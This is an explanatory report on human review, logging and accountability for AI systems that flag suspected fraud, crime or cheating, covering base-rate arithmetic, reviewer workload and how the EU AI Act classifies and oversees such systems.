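# Human Oversight, Record-Keeping and Named Accountability for AI Detection Systems

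## What is an AI detection system, and what do regulators ask of it?

An AI detection system is software that uses AI to flag a person, transaction, item of content or event as a suspected case of something. Banks use these systems to find fraud and money laundering, police forces to find wanted people, and universities to find cheating in exams. Bank staff usually call a flag an alert, and police usually call it a match. Because a flag is only a suspicion, somebody still has to decide whether to stop the payment, question the person or drop the matter. The rules on human review, records and responsibility mostly concern this step from suspicion to action.

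The main law in this field is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Its definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A fraud score counts as a prediction. The Act's requirements depend on which category the system's use falls into.

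### From score to action

Pix, Brazil's instant payment network, carried about 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025. Transfers settle in seconds and the paying bank cannot reverse them, so any check meant to stop a fraud has to happen before the money is sent. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of the network that follows each payment through these checks.

The software uses what the bank knows at that moment, which is the customer's past payments and some facts about the receiving account from a central directory, such as its age, its recent traffic and any fraud markers that other institutions have placed on it. It computes a numerical score that rises with the suspicion of fraud. Payments that score below a threshold the bank has fixed in advance go through, while those that score above it are flagged and wait for a reviewer, here a fraud analyst.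 The bank can also set a second, higher threshold, above which the system blocks the payment without human review.

A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious payment for review for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. An analyst can release or refuse the payment in that time, and if no analyst decides, it settles. The last step is appeal. Under a Brazilian rule of September 2026, an institution that marks a customer as a suspected fraudster is responsible for the mark, and the customer can contest it and must get a decision within seven days. Appeal matters to an innocent customer because the mark lasts five years and the institution that placed it must reject nearly every Pix payment to or from the account.

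Police follow the same steps more slowly, and nothing lapses after half an hour. British forces compare images of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, some 25,000 times a month. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software, a trained operator first reviews the candidates the software returns, an investigating officer then checks any match the operator confirms, and investigators look for corroboration before they act.

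### Where to set the threshold

The scores of innocent and guilty cases overlap. An honest customer who buys a phone at three in the morning in a foreign city can look like a thief, and a patient thief can look like an honest customer. Wherever the threshold sits, some innocent cases will score above it (false positives) and some guilty ones below it (missed cases). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the opposite. A detection rate is therefore close to worthless without the false positive rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker with no limit on false positives could catch every error by rejecting everything.

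The British face search shows how much the threshold can affect a system's results. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the image showed a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from the council's documents that the share of searches returning a possible match then dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

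Those percentages combine right and wrong candidates, so they do not show how many real suspects the higher threshold would have missed. They do make it hard to treat a threshold as a technical detail, because the people who set it decide how many innocent people come under suspicion, and sometimes which ones. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that in tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At the setting police use, the same software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where the database held a photograph of them.

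### Why most flags on rare events are wrong

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detection system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments. It therefore catches 900 frauds, misses 100, and produces 9,990 false flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, because legitimate payments far outnumber fraudulent ones.

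In general, if *b* is the share of cases that are real (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When *b* is very small, false positives far outnumber true positives. To raise precision to one half in this example, the bank would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09% without lowering its detection rate.

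Real fraud is often rarer than one payment in a thousand. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraud at 0.015% of payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area: 17.06 million out of 111.05 billion. For remote card payments, mostly online purchases, the rate was 0.068%. These counts cover frauds that went through, so the share among attempted payments is presumably somewhat higher. Here is the same hypothetical system at each rate:

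| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Frauds per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the example) | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.068% (remote card payments) | 680 | 612 | 9,993 | 5.8% |
| 0.015% (all card payments) | 150 | 135 | 9,999 | 1.3% |

Some detection systems perform much better. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a precision of 80.1% for a Microsoft security product, based on 1,088 alerts about suspected intrusions that customers graded. Customers graded only a small and uneven selection of alerts, so the true figure could differ, but it is clearly far above 8%.

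Published error rates can hide how often alerts are wrong, depending on whether the publisher divides by faces or by alerts. London's Metropolitan Police uses street cameras to compare passing faces with a watchlist. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, the cameras scanned about 7,720 faces and raised nine alerts, one of them false. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists this as a false alert rate of 0.01%, which is the rate per face; the rate per alert was 11%. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports an earlier overall figure from the same force of 0.0003% of more than three million faces. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, describes a British Transport Police trial that scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate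 per face was also about 0.0003%, but the precision, meaning the share of alerts that were correct, was zero.

### What it takes to check every flag

Assuming each flag takes five minutes to review, one person would need about 900 hours, or nearly 23 working weeks, to review the 10,890 flags in the example. They would spend more than 830 of those hours on innocent payments. At Pix's volume, the same rates would require about 5.4 million hours of review a month. That would take more than 30,000 full-time analysts, which is more than any payment network is going to hire.

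A law that requires a person to check every flag, but doesn't address staffing or what happens to flags nobody reviews, leaves most of the outcome to the organisation. The organisation can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold until its existing staff can handle the flags and miss more fraud, shorten each review, or, where flags expire, let them expire. In one Pix scenario that Zeimarani and colleagues simulated, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst had resolved them. Scheduling the same total staff hours around the times when alerts arrive cut that to 2%. Halving the team eliminated the advantage one flagging rule had over another.

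The rule makes no economic sense for very small payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studied payments by AI agents, programs that spend money on their owners' behalf. The median payment was $0.007, so at an assumed $1 per review, checking it costs 143 times the payment itself. Running the detector cost $138, including $123 for review, to protect $18 of payments. A person can still usefully examine an agent once enough evidence against it has built up, but not each payment. The problem goes away when typical payments rise above about $0.50.

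Reviewers also dismiss some real cases. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) used an illustrative model to compare minimal review with review of every alert. Full review cut the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection fell from 97.1% to 88.5% because the modelled analyst recognises only 90% of real attacks. In the payment example, an analyst with the same recognition rate would release another 90 frauds. Real reviewers may do better or worse. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, has the opposite effect, making them more likely to accept false alarms and less likely to dismiss real cases.

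One response is to give up case-by-case review for some systems. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in the decisions, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system run and steps in when something goes wrong. They put financial fraud detection in the "on the loop" group. That seems reasonable when a flag delays a payment by twenty minutes, but it is much harder to accept when a flag leads to a five-year fraud marker.

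### The three duties and the harms behind them

Regulators have mostly settled on three duties: human oversight, record-keeping and accountability.

Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor a system in use, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the AI Act, it aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The concern is that a machine's mistake will affect someone before anyone has checked it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is the standard example. It matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. *Human Oversight of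 Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, concludes that oversight is meaningful only when it improves decisions, and that having a human checker does not justify deploying a poor system.

Record-keeping guards against a different harm. Without adequate records, nobody can later work out what happened, so a person who wants to contest a flag has no recorded decision to challenge, and a regulator cannot see a pattern of errors. A log is a record of events that the system generates automatically. The Pix simulator's log stores the action for each payment, the time of settlement and whether a scoring rule, an analyst or the expiry of the hold decided the outcome. An audit trail combines such logs with a record of what people decided and why, in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the case.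 The Metropolitan Police's published table falls well short of that because it gives the threshold, the number of alerts and the outcomes for each deployment, but no reviewer and no reasons. An outsider could not learn from it who judged the false match in Croydon, or on what grounds, though the force may well hold more information internally.

Accountability is meant to keep responsibility from being lost between the software company, the organisation that uses the software and the employee who operates it. In the British face search case, police chiefs knew of the bias in September 2024, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found out only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner expressed disappointment that nobody had told the office sooner,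 despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of the opposite danger, a "moral crumple zone" in which the human nearest to an opaque system takes the blame for its failures. An analyst with five minutes per flag did not choose the threshold or the size of the team, so a sensible rule would place responsibility on whoever did.

### Who the duties fall on, and which laws impose them

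The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between two parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. A company that sells fraud-scoring software is a provider, and the bank that runs it is a deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both. *Recital 79*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes a specific person or organisation, the provider, responsible for bringing a high-risk system into use, regardless of who designed it. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, left the wording of both definitions unchanged.

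The AI Act is one of several laws that can apply to a flag. AI law governs how the provider builds the system and how the deployer runs it. Data protection law governs what an organisation may do with information about an identifiable person, whether or not AI is involved. Sector law governs the activity in which the flag arises, such as banking or policing, and may require an organisation to look for suspicious cases. When a European bank's software flags a customer's transfer, all three can apply, and a bank that complies with one may still be in breach of another.

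## Which detection systems does the EU AI Act cover, and from when?

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's most extensive duties, including human oversight and logging, apply only to high-risk systems. AI that a public agency uses to look for fraudulent benefit claims is high-risk, but much the same software is not when a bank uses it to look for fraudulent payments. The duties do not bind anyone yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

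Article 6 of the Act sets the test for high-risk status. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, is the most detailed guide to the test and contains many worked examples. The guidelines are not binding. Each provider classifies its own system, national market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

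### Regulated products and listed uses

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the use its provider intends.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, and that product must pass an assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Among detection systems, the most likely to qualify are medical devices, such as software that flags a suspected tumour on a scan.

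The Omnibus narrowed this route. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This excludes a camera that flags scratched paint in a car plant. A sensor that stops a saw when it detects a hand does have a safety function, but the saw is machinery, which the European Parliament and Council moved out of the reach of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

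Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk by their use, and it covers far more of the detection systems that flag people than Article 6(1) does. Annex III lists eight areas, including biometrics, education, policing and the courts, and names specific uses within each. A use not on the list is not high-risk under Article 6(2), however harmful it might be, but the Commission can amend the list.

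Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. An organisation that buys a tool not classed as high-risk and uses it for a listed high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

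Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so near-identical software can be classified differently. When a bank uses AI to spot altered identity cards and payslips in loan applications, the European Commission treats this as fraud detection and does not class the system as high-risk. If the police use AI to decide whether a document in a criminal case is forged, the system is high-risk, because Annex III lists the evaluation of evidence.

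### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

According to the European Commission, a system does not avoid high-risk classification just because it only flags cases and leaves the decision to a person. Human review does not change the system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight were also grounds for exemption, any provider could leave the high-risk category by promising the oversight that the category requires.

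In the draft's benefits example, an AI system flags applications for sickness benefit that show signs of fraud, and a human case handler then decides whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The system is still high-risk, because the flag determines whose application faces extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. This reasoning is sound. Most flags on rare events are wrong, so most of the people whose payments are delayed for review will be innocent, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

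Human involvement can matter indirectly because it may help a provider show that the system itself performs only a minor task, which is the subject of the exemption in Article 6(3).

### The Article 6(3) exemption, and why profiling rules it out

A provider can exempt a system that falls within an Annex III use if the system is meant to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates;
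- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as a drafted text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating a file.

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions to be exempt. The exemption does not extend to the product route. A provider that relies on it must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor the deployer owes any of the high-risk duties for that system. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. An authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

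Few systems that flag people will qualify for the exemption, because flagging a person is close to the opposite of what it covers. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. In its view, scoring or ranking a case is more than a procedural task, and evaluating a specific case is more than preparation. A tool that flags incomplete visa forms so that staff can send them back may be exempt, but one that flags implausible applicants could not be. A provider also cannot divide a system into small modules and exempt each of them, because the Commission looks at what the modules do together.

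Profiling rules out most of the remaining exemptions. It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as reliability, behaviour, health or movements. A system in an Annex III use that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The exemption is for systems that have no material influence on the outcome of a decision. A profile is a judgement about the person the decision concerns, so it is hard to see how it could fail to influence the outcome. The Commission adds that profiling in police work can undermine due process, data protection and equal treatment.

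Sorting people by personal data such as age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using their age and address to predict who is likely to cheat would be. A customs tool that scores containers by route, contents and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

Profiling removes the exemption only from a system that is already on the Annex III list. It does not in itself make a system high-risk, except in policing, where Annex III lists profiling as a use in its own right. A bank can therefore profile all its customers for signs of payment fraud without its system becoming high-risk.

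### How the draft sorts detection systems that flag people

The examples in the draft often come in near pairs:

| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Flagging applications for possible fraud | Directing an application to the right office |
| Exams | Watching for cheating during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| Biometrics | Searching a database for a face from CCTV footage | Matching a traveller's face to their own passport |
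| Policing | Flagging people as possible extremists from their online posts | Detecting gunshots, weapons or a fighting stance |
| Lending | Scoring credit, even in a tool that also checks for money laundering | Spotting forged documents in loan applications |
| Health and life insurance | Assessing an applicant's risk, even with a fraud feature built in | Checking whether a claim is valid |

**Benefits.** Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission reasons that claimants typically depend on the money and are in a weak position against the authority, and that a faulty system could single them out for inspection. Annex III does not cover claims by companies, and it may not cover some crude systems that did great damage. For example, Australia's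 Robodebt scheme reclaimed benefits, which is a listed use, but simple record-matching by fixed rules may not count as AI under the Act.

**Exams.** The Act lists monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission reads "during" strictly, so the student must be taking a controlled test while the system monitors them. Plagiarism checks on homework and essays are not covered because the student works unsupervised and the check comes afterwards. The same reasoning would presumably exclude software that looks for AI-written coursework. This would be awkward, because an accusation based on an essay can harm a student as much as one based on an exam camera.

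The draft also exempts one exam system, though the exemption looks hard to justify. In the Commission's example, a human supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI system to confirm or deny it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving the result of a completed human activity. But a suspicion barely qualifies as a completed activity, and the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that an improvement must leave the affected person's rights and legal position unchanged. Evaluating a student's behaviour from personal data also looks like profiling, which would rule out the exemption. A provider would be unwise to build a product on this example before the final guidelines confirm it.

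**Remote biometric identification** means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. It is on the list because technical errors can affect some groups more than others, and because people who feel watched may stay away from protests and meetings. The British searches of custody photographs would be high-risk if an EU police force ran them on images from CCTV. Live police cameras like those in Croydon would face a stricter rule. The Act bans real-time identification by police in public places, with a few exceptions, and systems that fall within an exception are still high-risk.

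The dividing line is whether people are actively involved, which means knowingly presenting themselves to the sensor. Telling them about the cameras is not enough. The European Commission therefore treats ceiling cameras that identify troublemakers after a stadium incident as high-risk, but not a face scanner at the stadium entrance that looks for banned fans. Nor does it treat as high-risk a scanner that checks everyone entering a fenced-off public event against a list of terrorism suspects. People do step up to that scanner deliberately, but they cannot get in otherwise, and cooperating does not help an innocent person whom it mistakes for a suspect.

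Searches that use no biometric data also fall outside the rules on biometric identification. Using software to follow a person through a station by their red scarf, or a car by its number plate, is not biometric identification, even though it may lead officers to the same suspect.

**Police profiling.** Annex III lists systems that profile people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. One high-risk example from the European Commission is a system that, when a child is missing, analyses the movements and past offences of registered sex offenders nearby and picks out possible suspects. The Act prohibits systems that predict a person's future crimes from profiling alone, unless objective facts already link the person to a crime.

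Gunshot detectors are excluded because they respond to sounds, and weapon detectors because they respond to objects. Maps that predict burglaries by neighbourhood are also excluded, so long as they do not evaluate individuals. The Commission also excludes video systems that detect running, raised arms or a fighting stance, because it considers that they assess whether behaviour might be unlawful without identifying anyone. This exclusion is the least secure, because the Commission itself counts behaviour and movements among the personal aspects involved in profiling, and officers who respond to a flag will approach a particular person. If a provider added any assessment of who the person is, or what they are likely to do next, the system would probably no longer be excluded.

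### Financial fraud and money laundering

Annex III does not list the monitoring that banks run on card transactions and transfers, so this monitoring needs no exception. The fraud exception matters in lending, because Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but excepts those used to detect financial fraud.

According to the European Commission, the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Such a system stays outside the high-risk category even if the bank later uses its output in the credit assessment. This is generous to lenders. Someone whose genuine payslip is marked as forged may lose the loan just as someone with a low credit score may, but only the credit-scoring system carries the high-risk duties. The Commission points to a recital of the Act under which fraud detection should not in general be high-risk. That is hard to reconcile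 with its treatment of benefit fraud, where being singled out for investigation is itself the harm. The difference makes more sense if the main concern is public power than if it is the effect of a false positive on the person.

The Act makes no such exception for life and health insurance. An insurer's system for assessing applicants' risk remains high-risk if it also checks for fraud, unless the fraud feature is in fact a separate system.

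Monitoring customers for money laundering is not one of the Act's listed uses, so tools that do it are also outside. The fraud exception does not apply to them, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud. Banks, accountants and other firms do this monitoring to meet their own legal obligations, so the Commission does not treat them as acting on behalf of the police. Financial intelligence units, the public bodies that analyse reports of suspicious transactions, are also outside while their work remains administrative.

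Two additions can bring a money-laundering tool inside:

- **Credit scoring.** The tool becomes high-risk if it is functionally linked to the evaluation of creditworthiness and the provider intends it for both purposes. A bank that wants one customer risk score for everything should expect the whole system to count as high-risk.
- **Personal profiles in police hands.** A police system that looks for suspicious patterns in amounts, timing and routing is outside. If the police enrich it with personal data and it assesses the characteristics of individuals, it is high-risk.

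The second line will be hard to draw in practice. The European Commission gives names and account numbers as examples of the personal data that make profiles possible, and few useful money-tracing systems could work without account numbers. The test has to be whether the system assesses the person or only the transactions. A system that ranks account holders by suspicion comes very close to assessing the person.

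### Have the final guidelines arrived?

*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), from the legal newsletter datalawgy, notes that the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026. The draft came more than three months late. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the consultation then ran until 23 July, a month longer than planned, and the Commission promised to incorporate the feedback into a final version by the end of 2026.

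Adoption was still unconfirmed in early December 2026, so there is no final text to compare with the draft. The exam supervisor and the video systems that detect unusual movement are obvious points for the Commission to change or explain. Until it does, market surveillance authorities are likely to start from the draft, so a provider that departs from it will need at least a well-documented reason.

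### When the rules start to apply

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The delay does not affect the ban on most real-time face recognition by police, which has applied since February 2025.

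The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by a final deadline whether or not its design changes.

| System | New, or significantly redesigned | Already on the market, design unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III use, private deployers | 2 December 2027 | No deadline |
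| Annex III use, public authorities | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |
| Regulated product | 2 August 2028 | No deadline, or 2 August 2030 if for public authorities |

AI components of the EU's own large border and police databases follow a separate timetable, which for older components ends on 31 December 2030.

The rule for existing systems protects a whole model, not only the copies already in use. According to a recital to the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations, provided the design stays the same. A company that sells one copy of an exam-monitoring system in November 2027 could still be selling that design to private colleges in 2035 without being subject to the high-risk rules.

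Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers retrain detection systems as offenders adapt, and deployers adjust thresholds. The Omnibus does not specify whether either is a change of design. If retraining counts, most systems in active use will come under the rules within a few years. If it doesn't, providers have a reason to keep selling an old architecture for as long as customers will buy it.

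### The reasons for the delay, and the case against it

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards for how providers should comply were not ready and many member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. In their view, keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs more than was justified.

The record on standards supports them. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to guess whether it complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October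 2026, and the others were still in development.

An obvious objection is that the delay harms the people these systems flag. A benefit claimant whom a system wrongly flags in early 2027 will lack safeguards the original Act would have provided by then, though data protection law still applies. The Omnibus recitals nonetheless describe its measures as simplification that leaves the level of protection intact. The rule on existing systems makes the gap in protection worse, since every model that reaches the market during the extra sixteen months can stay outside the high-risk rules until 2030, or indefinitely if its customers are private.

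The Omnibus also postponed more duties than the reasons for the delay justify. Missing standards are a real obstacle for a provider that must prove the accuracy of a face-matching algorithm. But a benefits agency that must assign a competent person to oversee its system could do so without any technical standard, and the Omnibus postponed that duty too.

The new dates also do not depend on the standards being finished. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent the delay from becoming open-ended by default. But if the standards bodies are late again, companies that held off preparing will repeat in 2027 the argument for delay that persuaded legislators in 2026.

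## What does human oversight require under the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to do so. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change the oversight rules in either article. Neither article requires a person to check every flag, except where a system identifies people remotely from their biometric data.

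### What the provider must build

People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

The European Commission's draft guidelines describe a system that flags sickness benefit claims for a case handler to examine. Its provider might build a screen that shows the reasons for each flag beside the claimant's documents, and leave the agency using the system to have a second colleague check every refusal. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, and the agency must follow those instructions. If an agency puts its own name or trade mark on a high-risk system it has bought, it counts as the provider (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026) and must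 meet the design duties itself.

### What a reviewer of benefit-fraud flags must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and the measures the provider used. They need not include precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually fraudulent. The provider usually couldn't supply this figure because it depends on how common fraud is among the agency's own claimants. Suppose a system catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, then 10,000 claims produce 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, a precision of 27%. A reviewer who has seen only the 90% in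 the manual will overestimate how often flags are correct, so the agency has to calculate the precision for its own claims and tell its staff. Someone also needs to monitor flags across all claims, since a reviewer who sees thirty files a week may never notice that a redesigned form has doubled the flags on one group of claimants.

Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. In a benefits office, for example, a reviewer who reads the system's flag before the file may treat an ordinary gap in the paperwork as confirmation that the flag is correct.

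The people overseeing the system must also be able to interpret its output correctly. A fraud score of 87 could mean that a claim has an 87% chance of being fraudulent, or only that it ranks above 87% of other claims, and those call for very different treatment.

A reviewer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, which here means paying a flagged claim. An override button isn't enough if paying a claim requires a manager's signature but refusing it doesn't, or if targets reward volume, as they did in Robodebt.

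The last item is the power to interrupt the system, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The safe state is less obvious for detection software than for a saw. If a benefits agency holds every flagged payment until someone reviews it, switching off the software leaves people already flagged waiting for their money. A safe state would presumably mean releasing those payments or moving them to a manual check. The Act does not seem to require one person to hold all these powers, so a case handler could override individual flags while a senior official decides whether to stop the system.

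### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article doesn't explain what is necessary. For a benefit-fraud reviewer, competence should include knowing the rules on sickness benefit as well as the software, and authority should mean being able to release a payment.

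The requirement to provide support is the closest the article comes to addressing staffing. The article sets no minimum time per flag and no maximum caseload, so an agency that allows three minutes to review a forty-page claim is in breach only if time counts as support. Time should count, because a reviewer without enough of it cannot use their competence, training or authority.

The Act does not explicitly require deployers to exercise oversight. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, sets out how a deployer might exploit this. The provider only has to make oversight possible. Article 26(2) specifies who should oversee the system, but arguably not whether anyone must. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and the Act expressly requires human verification only for remote biometric identification. A deployer could therefore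 argue that oversight is voluntary for all other systems.

The commentary rejects this reading, and its arguments are stronger. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must contain oversight measures. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they implement oversight, which assumes that they have some. The recitals treat oversight as necessary to reduce the risks. But the argument from the instructions, which is the most direct, fails if a careless provider leaves oversight out of them. A sentence requiring deployers to ensure effective oversight would settle the question. The commentary drafts one, but the 2026 amendments did not add it.

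The monitoring duties are clearer. A deployer must watch how the system operates and, where it controls the input data, make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must:

- inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay;
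- suspend its use of the system.

The deployer must inform the provider immediately after a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a system that discriminates can cause one even if nobody is injured. A financial institution meets the general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

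The suspension rule would have made a difference in the British face search case, where police chiefs kept using software they knew to be biased. Once the high-risk rules apply to its system, an EU police force with the same knowledge would have to report the problem promptly and stop searching, unless it could show that the bias posed no risk to fundamental rights. But the rule depends on what the deployer has reason to believe, so an agency that never breaks down its false positives by sex, age or ethnicity is less likely to find a reason to suspend use of its system.

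### How the 2026 amendments softened the duty on AI literacy

Article 4 applies to all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. The Act's general provisions, which include Article 4, have applied since 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline. Article 4 therefore already covers the bank employees who review payment-fraud alerts, although Article 14 does not.

The 2024 version of the Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee a specific level in any individual. Organisations must still consider their employees' experience and training and the people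 on whom they use the system. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The old wording of Article 4 let an authority ask whether a bank's fraud team knew enough. Now the authority can ask only whether the bank took steps to help the team learn, and a short online course might be enough. The change should matter less for high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) still requires the necessary competence and training, and *In Principle* cites a recital that counts an adequate level of AI literacy as part of competence. It matters more for a bank's fraud analysts, because the weakened Article 4 is the Act's only rule on what they should know.

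### Stricter rules for remote biometric identification

A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exception has to come from the law. The exception is available to authorities that can arrest or deport people, but not to a stadium operator.

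Article 14 doesn't define "separately", though the value of the second check depends on what it means. If two reviewers each accept one in ten false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. If one knows that the other has already said yes, or both are looking at the same blurred still, the figure will be closer to one in ten. In British custody-photograph searches, the investigating officer sees only the candidates that the operator has already confirmed, so it is hard to call the officer's check separate.

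Police also need outside permission for many uses. The rules differ for live identification in public places and for retrospective searches of recorded material:

| | Live | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Searches linked to a crime, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person |
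| Who authorises | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review |
| Latest time to apply | Before use; within 24 hours if urgent | Within 48 hours |
| If the answer is no | Stop at once and delete all data and results | Stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search |
| No authorisation needed | No exemption | First identification of a potential suspect, based on objective facts directly linked to the crime |

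Live identification is lawful only in member states that have passed a law allowing it. Police may use it only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and the authorisation must limit the time, the area and the people concerned. The force must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, though in an emergency it can register afterwards. It must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

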